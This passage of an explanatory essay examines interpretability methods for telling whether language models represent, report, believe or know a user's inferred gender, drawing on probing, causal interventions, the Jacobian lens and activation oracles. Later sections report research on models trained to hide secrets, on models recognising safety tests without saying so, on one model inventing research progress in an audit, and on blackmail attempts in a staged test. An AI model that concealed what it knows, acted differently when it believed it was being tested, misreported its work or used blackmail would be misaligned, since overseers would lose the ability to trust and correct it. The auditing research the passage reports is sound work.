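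One remedy is to test the alignment on new cases. The non-linear alignment scored poorly when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data. An untrained network is also a useful control for linear alignments. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS couldn't manipulate small untrained networks, but its score rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input.

The other remedy is to allow only linear alignments. This raises the same problem as choosing a family of decoders, because a linear alignment could miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that encode variables this way, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. It also cites evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly, though the success of the linear "mine,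 theirs or empty" probe suggests otherwise. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear alignments but admit that they can't formally justify the preference, and the best justification available is the same as for linear probes.

### Dormant pathways

Even a linear swap can produce the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3. Only h3 carries x to the output, because h1 has a weight of 0 and h2 is always 0.

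With a base of 1, a source of 5 and the direction halfway between h1 and h2, the swap changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. We would expect that output if the direction carried the input. But the swap took the difference between the two inputs from h1, which has no effect on the output, and passed it to h2, which the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on the task of naming a recipient. The direction was in an MLP layer, a part of the transformer that processes each token separately. Swapping values along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Yet replacing the layer's entire activation, which should have transferred at least as much information, slightly strengthened the preference. Removing the part of the direction that couldn't affect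 the output cut the reduction to 13.5%. The same removal lowered the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They note that swaps along the MLP direction changed only about 4% of the model's answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial shift still matters because several components often contribute to one answer. That is true, but a shift this small makes swapping along the MLP direction at most a weak example of an intervention that passes the test.

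Wu and colleagues also apply the removal check to h3 in the copying network. After they remove the part that can't affect the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the direction that carries the signal. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' formula, the swap gives 5 again, but so does the same procedure on the misleading direction. With or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in such a small example.

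Replacing the whole component is a more useful check. If swapping one direction changes the answer but swapping the whole component that contains it does not, the direction probably doesn't carry the variable when the network runs normally. Wu and colleagues also object to experiments that learn a direction from a single pair of facts, because the learned direction may simply transplant the source's answer. They recommend learning it from many pairs and testing it on other pairs.

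### Joining two unrelated directions

A swap can mislead even without a dormant pathway. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows such a rule. They still found a linear alignment, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which swapping a male subject for a female one made plural verbs more likely in Pythia 1B, a small open model. The alignment had joined a direction that separates men from women to another that controls the verb.

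This is a serious problem for the ballet case. A search could combine a model's gender direction with one that shifts its answer between nursing and medicine. Swapping "woman" for "man" along the combined direction would change the advice as expected, even if gender had never affected it before.

A more realistic example in *Parasite Features* concerns addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to more than 9, which requires carrying a 1. Replacing "carry" with "don't carry" from another sum should change the answer to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, the slightly more flexible alignment could produce such changes, but rotations could not. Yet removing the two dimensions that this alignment had found reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. A backup could partly explain why accuracy fell so little, but the model evidently didn't need those dimensions to add.

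The researchers also mapped how the output changed across the two dimensions. In both misleading cases, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, a single direction did both. *Parasite Features* proves that rotations can fail in the same way under stricter conditions, so limiting the search to rotations doesn't fully solve the problem.

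It also helps to choose the direction without using the result under test. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them. In the dancer example, researchers could learn the gender direction from the model's choice of pronouns and then test it on career advice. A coincidental link to the advice would still be possible but much less likely.

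### Activations the network never produces

A swap combines parts of two activations, and the result may be unlike anything the network normally computes. Suppose all the activations for one kind of input lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical one from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such unusual activations with three common methods, including DAS. It also notes that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

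Such a departure from natural activations is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it can also trigger computations that don't occur in ordinary use, and these may happen to produce the expected answer. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for large departures to the search. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They describe the penalty as an initial step.

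Keeping edited activations close to natural ones doesn't rule out the problem in *Parasite Features*, though. The direction that controls verb number is active in ordinary sentences, so an edited activation can resemble one the network would produce for a different subject.

### When several algorithms fit

A high IIA also doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many algorithms can match the same network. Sometimes these algorithms are compatible. In one of Geiger and colleagues' object-matching networks, an algorithm that compares both pairs and one that compares only the left pair each scored 99%. Both can be correct because a network that makes both comparisons also makes the left one.

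Rival explanations remain possible because agreement after interventions doesn't by itself establish where each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. The paper therefore requires that each concept have its own block of coordinates, and that changing the block correspond to changing the concept. A model's representation of a user's gender would then have to be separate from its representation of her hobby.

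A chatbot that suggests nursing to a dancer might represent "woman", or only "has a stereotypically feminine hobby". Both explanations predict a shift towards medicine when the source is a man who wrestles. When the source is a woman who wrestles, the suggestion should still be nursing if the state represents gender, but should move towards medicine if it represents the kind of hobby.

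## Whether the model can report what it represents

An internal state is reportable if the model can describe what the state represents and the description depends on that state. We can ask a chatbot whether it represents a user who dances ballet as a woman or only as someone with a feminine hobby, but its answer can come from a different internal state than its advice to that user. Reportability is therefore separate from decodability and causal use.

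Models differ in whether they can state a conclusion they have left unspoken. A chatbot that represents the dancer as a woman might say so as soon as she asks. It might instead say it has no idea, because its developers trained it to, but still reveal the answer under indirect questioning. X's recommender can't state its conclusion in response to any question, because it can't produce sentences.

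### What the model would say if interrupted

At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Researchers can use these probabilities to find out what a model would answer before it does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and told it to write several lines before its verdict. At each token before the verdict, they computed

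δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) is the total probability of a fixed set of continuations that state "yes". A δ of 2 means that "yes" gets about 88% of the probability shared between the two answers. They count the model as committed once it favours its eventual answer by at least that much and doesn't change sides before the answer appears.

Zhang and colleagues use δ, a reasonable measure of what the model would say if it had to answer at a given moment. They don't equate δ with belief, since it depends on which phrases count as "yes" and "no". In the main experiments, the model was committed 17 to 31 tokens, on average, before its text revealed the answer, which shows that some conclusions are unspoken only until the text reaches them. In a task that compared two sums, the model also settled on eight wrong answers about 19 tokens in advance. Steering the activations shifted δ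 but didn't reliably change the written answer.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can compute δ only if they know the question and its possible answers in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. With it, researchers can look for words that a model is ready to use, and they don't need to ask the model anything. Gurnee and colleagues test it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

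The researchers first measure how a tiny change to each number in a layer's activation would change the residual stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. They average it over many tokens in 1,000 passages of text to get a single matrix J for the layer. To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J, which estimates what h would typically contribute to the last layer. They then apply the model's own final step:

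lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W holds the weights the model uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

Each word therefore has its own direction at each layer. In the toy network, suppose the direction for "woman" is (0.2, 0, 0.3) and the one for "man" is (−0.1, 0.1, 0). Without the rescaling, the dancer's activation (2, −1, 4) scores 0.4 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.6 for "woman" and −0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = −0.3 for "man", so "woman" ranks higher.

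The averaging is meant to separate what a model is generally ready to output from what it is about to output in one conversation. A pattern might make "nursing" more likely only because the user has asked about careers. Over a thousand unrelated passages, that effect should mostly disappear, while the effect of a pattern that makes the model output "woman" in many contexts should remain. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats a middle layer as though it were the last. It works fairly well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

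The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a readout with "woman" and "ballet" wouldn't show whether the woman was the user or her sister. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could say or whether they contain something the lens fails to read. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

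### A limited workspace

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the patterns their lens reads play a similar role in a language model, as a small shared store that the model uses for reports and flexible reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

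The store is small. Typically about 25 word patterns are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readout at any one point.

In a simple test of reporting, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer, and when they replaced it with "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". We would expect this, because the lens is built from effects on output words. A better test split Claude's overall activation pattern for a concept into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for the lens part of another concept put that other concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. A swap of the same size in the remainder did so in 5%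 of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the lens patterns in later layers.

The same patterns also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down, although the way the lens is built doesn't guarantee this. In 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider's legs, swapping the intermediate concept for another led Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time. Erasing the ten strongest lens patterns at each token, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on such questions to almost zero but barely affected simpler tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

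A model can also use a fact without putting it in this store. In one experiment, Claude read a passage with lines of roughly equal length and received one of three instructions. The researchers then edited the lens patterns, changing any line length in the forties to one in the sixties.

| Instruction | Are numbers in the readout? | Normal response | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | No | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
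| Give the line length | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | Yes | F | S |

Claude must have some measure of the line's length to break it correctly. This measure isn't in the form Claude reports from, but Claude can produce a reportable version when a question calls for it. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the research, describes a similar result for the Spanish passage as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which lets the model report it explicitly.

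This matters for the ballet case because a stereotype could plausibly be processed automatically. A state representing gender could push the advice towards nursing without "woman" ever appearing in the readout. If the dancer then asked the model what gender it took her to be, it might form a second, reportable state to answer her.

The division isn't always clear-cut. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another changed the answers to a range of questions correctly in only 76 of 192 trials, and failures were more common when the original concept had been weak in the readout. Number swaps failed especially often. Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

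### How a fact becomes reportable

The word "workspace" suggests a gate that lets some facts in and keeps others out. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. The model read passages in different languages, each with several alternative instructions. One was to name the language, another was to look up the language's symbol in a table, and a control was to answer a yes-or-no question that didn't depend on the language.

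The language's name ranked higher in the lens readout when the task required it. But a single linear probe could identify the language under every instruction, so the information was available even when the task didn't require it. The probe's accuracy was 58% in the control and 81% when the model had to name the language, compared with 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Mazaheri then transplanted activations between passages at the token where the model gives its answer. Around layer 39, this transferred the language at least 17 times more strongly than at any earlier layer tested. Most of the effect came through attention, which moves information between tokens. The model therefore seems to collect the fact at the answer token, and to do so much more when the task calls for it. This is evidence against a gate that reveals a fact already present at that token. The experiments don't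 show what route the information takes from the passage to the answer.

Mazaheri also found that three components changed the lens readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but that their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. A prominent word in the readout may therefore contribute little to what the model does.

### A true answer behind a false one

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways. When they assumed the falsehood in a question about something else, such as the weather in "Sydney, the capital of Australia", the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When they asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for between one and four.

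The truth counts as "suppressed" here if the model's text repeats the falsehood while the true word ranks high in the lens readout. Erasing the lens direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 suppressed cases. Erasing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word, restored it in none.

"Suppressed" is a strong word for this, because a model that describes Sydney's weather has not been asked to name the capital, and people often let a false premise pass too. The erasure is also hard to interpret, because a word's lens direction is defined as one that makes the model more likely to write that word. Removing the false word's direction may just have blocked that word and left the true one as the next most likely. The result still shows that the model was able to state the truth in those 11 cases.

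Davide and Collovà also trained a probe that detected truth with 77% accuracy, but erasing its direction restored no answers. They conclude that information can be decodable from a model without controlling what the model writes. The conclusion is sound, but this comparison adds little support for it, because the probe targeted truth in general at an early layer, while the lens targeted one particular word at later layers.

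### Models trained to deny what they use

Unlike Minerva's developers, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hide facts, in three settings. One model gives hints about a secret word without writing it. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing what it says. The third is the model that denies knowing the user's gender while giving advice suited to that gender.

To check that this third model used the fact, the researchers asked it questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depended on the user's gender and nothing in the question hinted at that gender. It did far better than the original model, and about as well as the original did when told the gender. But this model had learned during training that all its users were of one gender, rather than inferring it from a user's message, so what it learned is closer to a standing assumption than to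 the inference in the ballet case.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. When it was shown an ordinary conversation, its guesses usually improved if it was also given words or features read from the secret-keeper's activations. The same kind of information from the original model generally didn't help.

The auditor's task was harder when it saw only a direct question and a refusal. Information from the activations still helped it identify the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but methods that didn't need the activations worked better. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time in those two settings when the secret-keeper had to continue a partly written answer or write the user's side of the conversation. None of the methods worked well for the secret word.

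Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question about a secret without retrieving it, so the activations often contain no trace of the secret at that moment. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a conclusion, and so is failing to find the conclusion in the activations during the denial. An auditor should also examine the activations while the model is giving advice that depends on the secret.

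The researchers also corrected their first draft, in which reading the secret word from the activations worked unrealistically well. They had trained the models on too narrow a set of conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret at all times. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data reduced this bias. Secrets that arise during a commercial model's much longer training may be even harder to read.

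### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer, in ordinary language, questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by further training a copy of the model whose activations it would read. They inserted activations into the copy's processing alongside a question such as "Is this statement true?". The roughly one million training examples covered the model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after a set of activations.

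They tested the oracles on the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. The oracles identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On the encoded instruction, they scored 59%, compared with 52%. In two of the three settings, they also matched or beat the best method that didn't use activations.

But the oracle may be making the inference itself. It could recover the word "ballet" from the dancer's activations and infer "woman" from its own knowledge. Hewitt and Liang raised the same worry about probes, and it is more serious here because the oracle has all of a language model's knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues partly address it. The prompts in their tests didn't contain the secrets, and they had never trained the oracle on a secret-keeper's activations. An oracle that finds the word "gold" under those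 conditions must have got some information about it from the activations.

That answer doesn't apply to the dancer, whose message does contain evidence of her gender. A better check would be to replace "woman" with "man" in the activations, leave "ballet" in place, and ask the oracle again. If it still answered "a woman", it would probably be inferring her gender from "ballet".

Oracles can also fail to report what the activations represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests of publicly released oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

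### Whether the answer comes from the state

A model can have the same problem with its own states, since it may answer "a woman" by working it out again from "ballet".

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, which the paper calls privileged access. The report must also come from a second-order representation, one about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

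Singh and colleagues re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the initial word vectors did about as well as the models or better. When they derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in activation space with no connection to meaning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. The models had probably been classifying the text rather than observing their own activations.

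Singh and colleagues also tested claims that models can detect when researchers insert a concept into their activations. They compared normal runs, runs with altered activations, and runs where only the prompt changed, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported the prompt changes as insertions too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the cases apart. Their reports may have reflected only that something was unusual. The researchers did not have access to the version of Claude behind the original claim.

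This is a good argument against calling such reports introspection, but reportability requires less than introspection does. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", Claude said the passage was in French, even though the text was still in Spanish. Its answer must have depended on its internal state and not just on the text. This meets the condition of privileged access, and it doesn't require Claude to represent that it represents anything.

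### Recognising a test without saying so

A model can behave differently when it recognises a safety test, so Anthropic has looked in its audits for cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't report it. Anthropic discusses some of its findings in system cards, which are documents where a developer describes a model's testing.

In a related case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing program gave the model fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model left them out of its reply and described invented research progress instead. Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens at the point where the model was reading the results, and found "fake", "injection" and "fraud" near the top. The reply fits the interpretation that the model took the results to be fake, since a model that believed them would probably have mentioned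 them.

A broader check used audit transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. Another method, the natural language autoencoder, converts an activation into a written description, and a second component tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. This method flagged 198 of about 94,000 points where the model was about to respond. At those 198 points, the description included a statement that the situation was a test, but the model's output did not.

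To check this, the researchers used the lens to build a score that compares "fictional" and "simulation" with a hundred unrelated words. The score separated flagged points from unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.853. Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the score in all six sets of evaluations they tried. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score in all eleven sets tested, and the drop was clear in eight.

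In the staged blackmail test, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, so this isn't a clear example of unreported awareness. Erasing the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario" reduced that share to 3% and raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

This evidence is better for comparing sets of prompts than for judging a single conversation. The AUC measures whether two methods agree about the same activations, and both could be wrong. Flagged points are also very rare. A threshold on the lens score that caught 80% of them and a quarter of the unflagged points, which would be consistent with that AUC, would pick out about 160 flagged points and more than 23,000 others. "Fictional" could also rank high just because a user is discussing a novel.

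## What belief and knowledge require beyond representation

A model can represent a proposition without believing it. Suppose the person asking for career advice is a novelist, and the ballet dancer is a character in her book. The model might then represent the dancer as a woman even though the dancer doesn't exist. It can also represent what a user thinks, what a quoted newspaper alleges, or a falsehood it has been instructed to defend. A probe could recover any of these representations, later layers could use them, and swapping them could change the reply in the expected way.

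### Keeping track of what others believe

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes trained on individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Probes on many heads could predict what an all-seeing observer of a story would believe. Probes on most heads did no better than a baseline at predicting what the main character believed, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. When the character is mistaken, such a model represents both the character's belief and the observer's, which can't both be true, so at least one of them is probably not the model's own belief.

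A probe may not be able to distinguish what a model takes to be true from what it represents a character as believing. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports that, in three open models, swapping the representation of a character's belief with that of reality moved the answer 87–95% of the way to the inserted value. The models seem to store a value such as "blue" in the same form in both cases, and to use a separate mechanism to select the one a question asks about. If so, finding "blue" in that shared form doesn't show that the model takes anything to be blue, because the value may belong only to a character's belief.

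### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that a representation should meet to be called a belief. The kind of representation they consider is an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and helps determine the output.

Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. A flattering chatbot might instead tag each sentence according to whether the user would agree with it. If the user is consistent but badly misinformed, the tag could be coherent, work the same way on every subject and shape every reply, and fail only on accuracy because it tracks the user's beliefs and not the facts. A model that meets the accuracy condition can still have false beliefs. Researchers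 use easy questions to find the tag, much as someone learning a foreign speaker's language starts with remarks about the weather, and can then use the tag to look for errors on other questions. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but rejected this because it is much harder to check.

Coherence requires the tag to respect logic and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A tag that ignored the word "not" would be incoherent because it would mark both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, even if it were right about sentences without negation on every subject and the model relied on it.

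Uniformity requires the same decoder to work across subjects. A model might mark truth along one direction for cities and another for plants, and each direction might be accurate, coherent and used by the model. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. They include the condition because researchers want to find out what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves, which requires a decoder that works on subjects outside its training data. They also expect that better tools will make more complicated representations count as uniform. Whether a model meets the condition therefore depends partly on our tools, so failing it is weak evidence that the model has no beliefs.

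The use condition requires the model to rely on the tag as one relies on a belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Reversing his tips gives accurate forecasts, which might also be coherent and cover every kind of stock. But the uncle invests on his own forecasts, so the reversed ones aren't his beliefs. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real representation with this weakness. A probe could identify how expert the model's audience was, but steering along the probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour as predicted.

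Steering can show that a state has effects without showing that they are the effects of a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls this a weak, "role-neutral" form of use. Herrmann and Levinstein give a more specific example, in which a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then picks the newspaper, it has acted as someone who lost that belief would. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides evidence of this kind from real models. Whether a model took back a wrong answer depended causally on whether it internally represented that answer as true.

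These conditions don't quite fit the ballet case, because a model could take the user to be a woman without having any general marker of truth, but researchers could adapt them to an internal state that represents the user's gender. The state should usually match the user's gender, respond correctly to "I'm not a man", work the same way whether the cue is a name, a job or a sport, and guide whatever depends on gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probing and steering results partly support the last two conditions, but they did not test how the state responds to negation.

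The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but that the evidence for stable dispositions is inconclusive.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early attempts to find a model's beliefs gave incoherent results. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods on Meta's LLaMA 30B. The first, from Azaria and Mitchell, trains probes on statements that researchers have labelled true or false. After training on six other subjects, the probes classified 81–83% of scientific facts and falsehoods correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes had learned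 something else that only partly overlaps with truth. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score to only 53–60%.

The second method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels. Burns and colleagues, who introduced it, reasoned that a model's beliefs should be consistent even on questions researchers can't answer. The method takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give the two sentences probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

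(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 every time. With 0.6 and 0.4 the loss is 0 + 0.16, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values however unsure the model is, so its outputs can't be the model's degrees of confidence.

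In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, CCS probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50–57%. At two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for sentences without "not" and at most 0.04 for sentences with it. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss almost perfectly. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to remove this difference, but the same adjustment didn't work here.

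Better adjustments might help, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the method has a deeper problem. For any property, the probabilities that a sentence has it and lacks it add up to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore pass the consistency test as well as a probe for "true". Supervised probes have a similar problem, because researchers can only label uncontroversial sentences, and most of those are also commonly believed.

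The negative results may also be partly due to which layers the researchers probed. They used the last layer of a 60-layer model and two others close to it, and a commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, argued that the middle layers would have been better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and reports that the information was harder to read in later layers. A comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes experiments in which such probes generalised better in larger models.

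### Newer probes for belief

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They trained linear probes, with controls, on both the residual stream and single attention heads. Large models distinguished truth from falsehood well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, as measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets. Training the probes on varied data made their directions consistent across subjects. Results were particularly encouraging for individual heads.

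Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does. Their evidence is much better than what the early probes provided. But finding only moderate coherence is a limitation, since coherence was the condition those probes failed to meet. Uniformity that comes from training on varied data is also less impressive if the data already cover the subjects researchers want to use the probe on.

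Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, think most truth probes start from three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single direction, which leaves no place for statements the model knows nothing about. The second is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for judging it false. The third is that the model's judgment of a sentence is encoded at the last token.

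They built a method that examines every token of a statement, with separate linear probes for "true", "false" and "neither". They tested it on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also invented names to produce statements no model could know about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

The older probes often labelled these invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The new method was more accurate and worked better on subjects outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" weren't opposites. Steering along its "true" direction had a standardised effect of 0.439 on the probability of the correct word, beyond its effect on a random word. The effect was 0.155 for the simplest older method and 0.411 for another older method.

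The comparison on invented statements somewhat favours the new method, because its training included such statements, while the older probes learned only "true" and "false". A probe might also label a statement about "Staakess" as "neither" because the name is unfamiliar, without detecting how the model judges the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names may not capture how models represent real gaps in knowledge. Statements about real but obscure towns would be a harder test.

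### Five definitions of knowledge

A model that believes the dancer is a woman may still not know it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. All but the third explicitly require a true belief, though they differ in what else they require.

| Definition | Further requirement | Evidence needed in the ballet case |
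|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | The model also believes everything that follows, and nothing that conflicts | Consistent answers to all related questions about the user |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | There is a rationale for the belief | Sound reasoning steps, or a source in the training data |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | A component that stores only what the model knows |
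| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Only the aim of truth produced the belief | A mechanism that infers from reliable evidence instead of guessing |
| Predictive success (Austin) | The belief leads to correct and relevant predictions | Mostly correct answers to the related questions that matter |

Fierro and colleagues illustrate some of these definitions with a small experiment on Llama 3 8B. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two claims together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so under the first definition the model doesn't know that they are. It does know under the second, because it gave a sound explanation when asked to reason step by step. It also knows under the fifth, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always a reliable guide.

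The first definition is too strict. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem. The problem with the second definition is that a model can write a good explanation that played no part in producing its answer. For an unspoken conclusion, the relevant justification is in the activations. Researchers would need to show that evidence such as "ballet" produced the state and is a good enough reason for the conclusion.

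The table follows Fierro and colleagues in assigning justified true belief to Nozick, but he is better known for requiring that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. In the ballet case, if the dancer had been a man and had sent the same message, the model would have computed exactly the same activations and still represented "woman". On Nozick's account it therefore doesn't know the dancer's gender, even when it is right. If the dancer had written "I am a woman", a man would probably not have sent the same message, so the model could meet the requirement.

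Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% accepting it, as did 57% of computer scientists. A large majority of philosophers and most computer scientists rejected the idea of a knowledge bank. On whether current language models know things, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More thought such models could know things in theory, with 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists saying yes. The sample was small and the opinions date from 2024, but they show that the choice of definition is more than a technicality.

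The virtue definition fits the ballet case poorly. A model trained to predict text will associate ballet with women because its training text does, whether or not that text is a reliable guide to dancers. If the model keeps assuming the user is a woman after he has said he is a man, as some models did in *Reading Between the Prompts*, truth clearly does not control the belief.

### Tacit knowledge and implicit belief

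Philosophers have two further notions for things people know or believe without ever stating them, and the two give different answers about the dancer.

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which together make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately, while another might have one internal state for each word and understand each sentence by combining two of them. Both understand the same sentences, but if the second speaker loses the state for one name, they stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. For Evans, tacitly knowing what that name means is having a single state that is causally responsible for the speaker's judgements about all ten sentences. Martin Davies later made the idea more precise by requiring the causal structure of the speaker's states to match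 the structure of the semantic theory.

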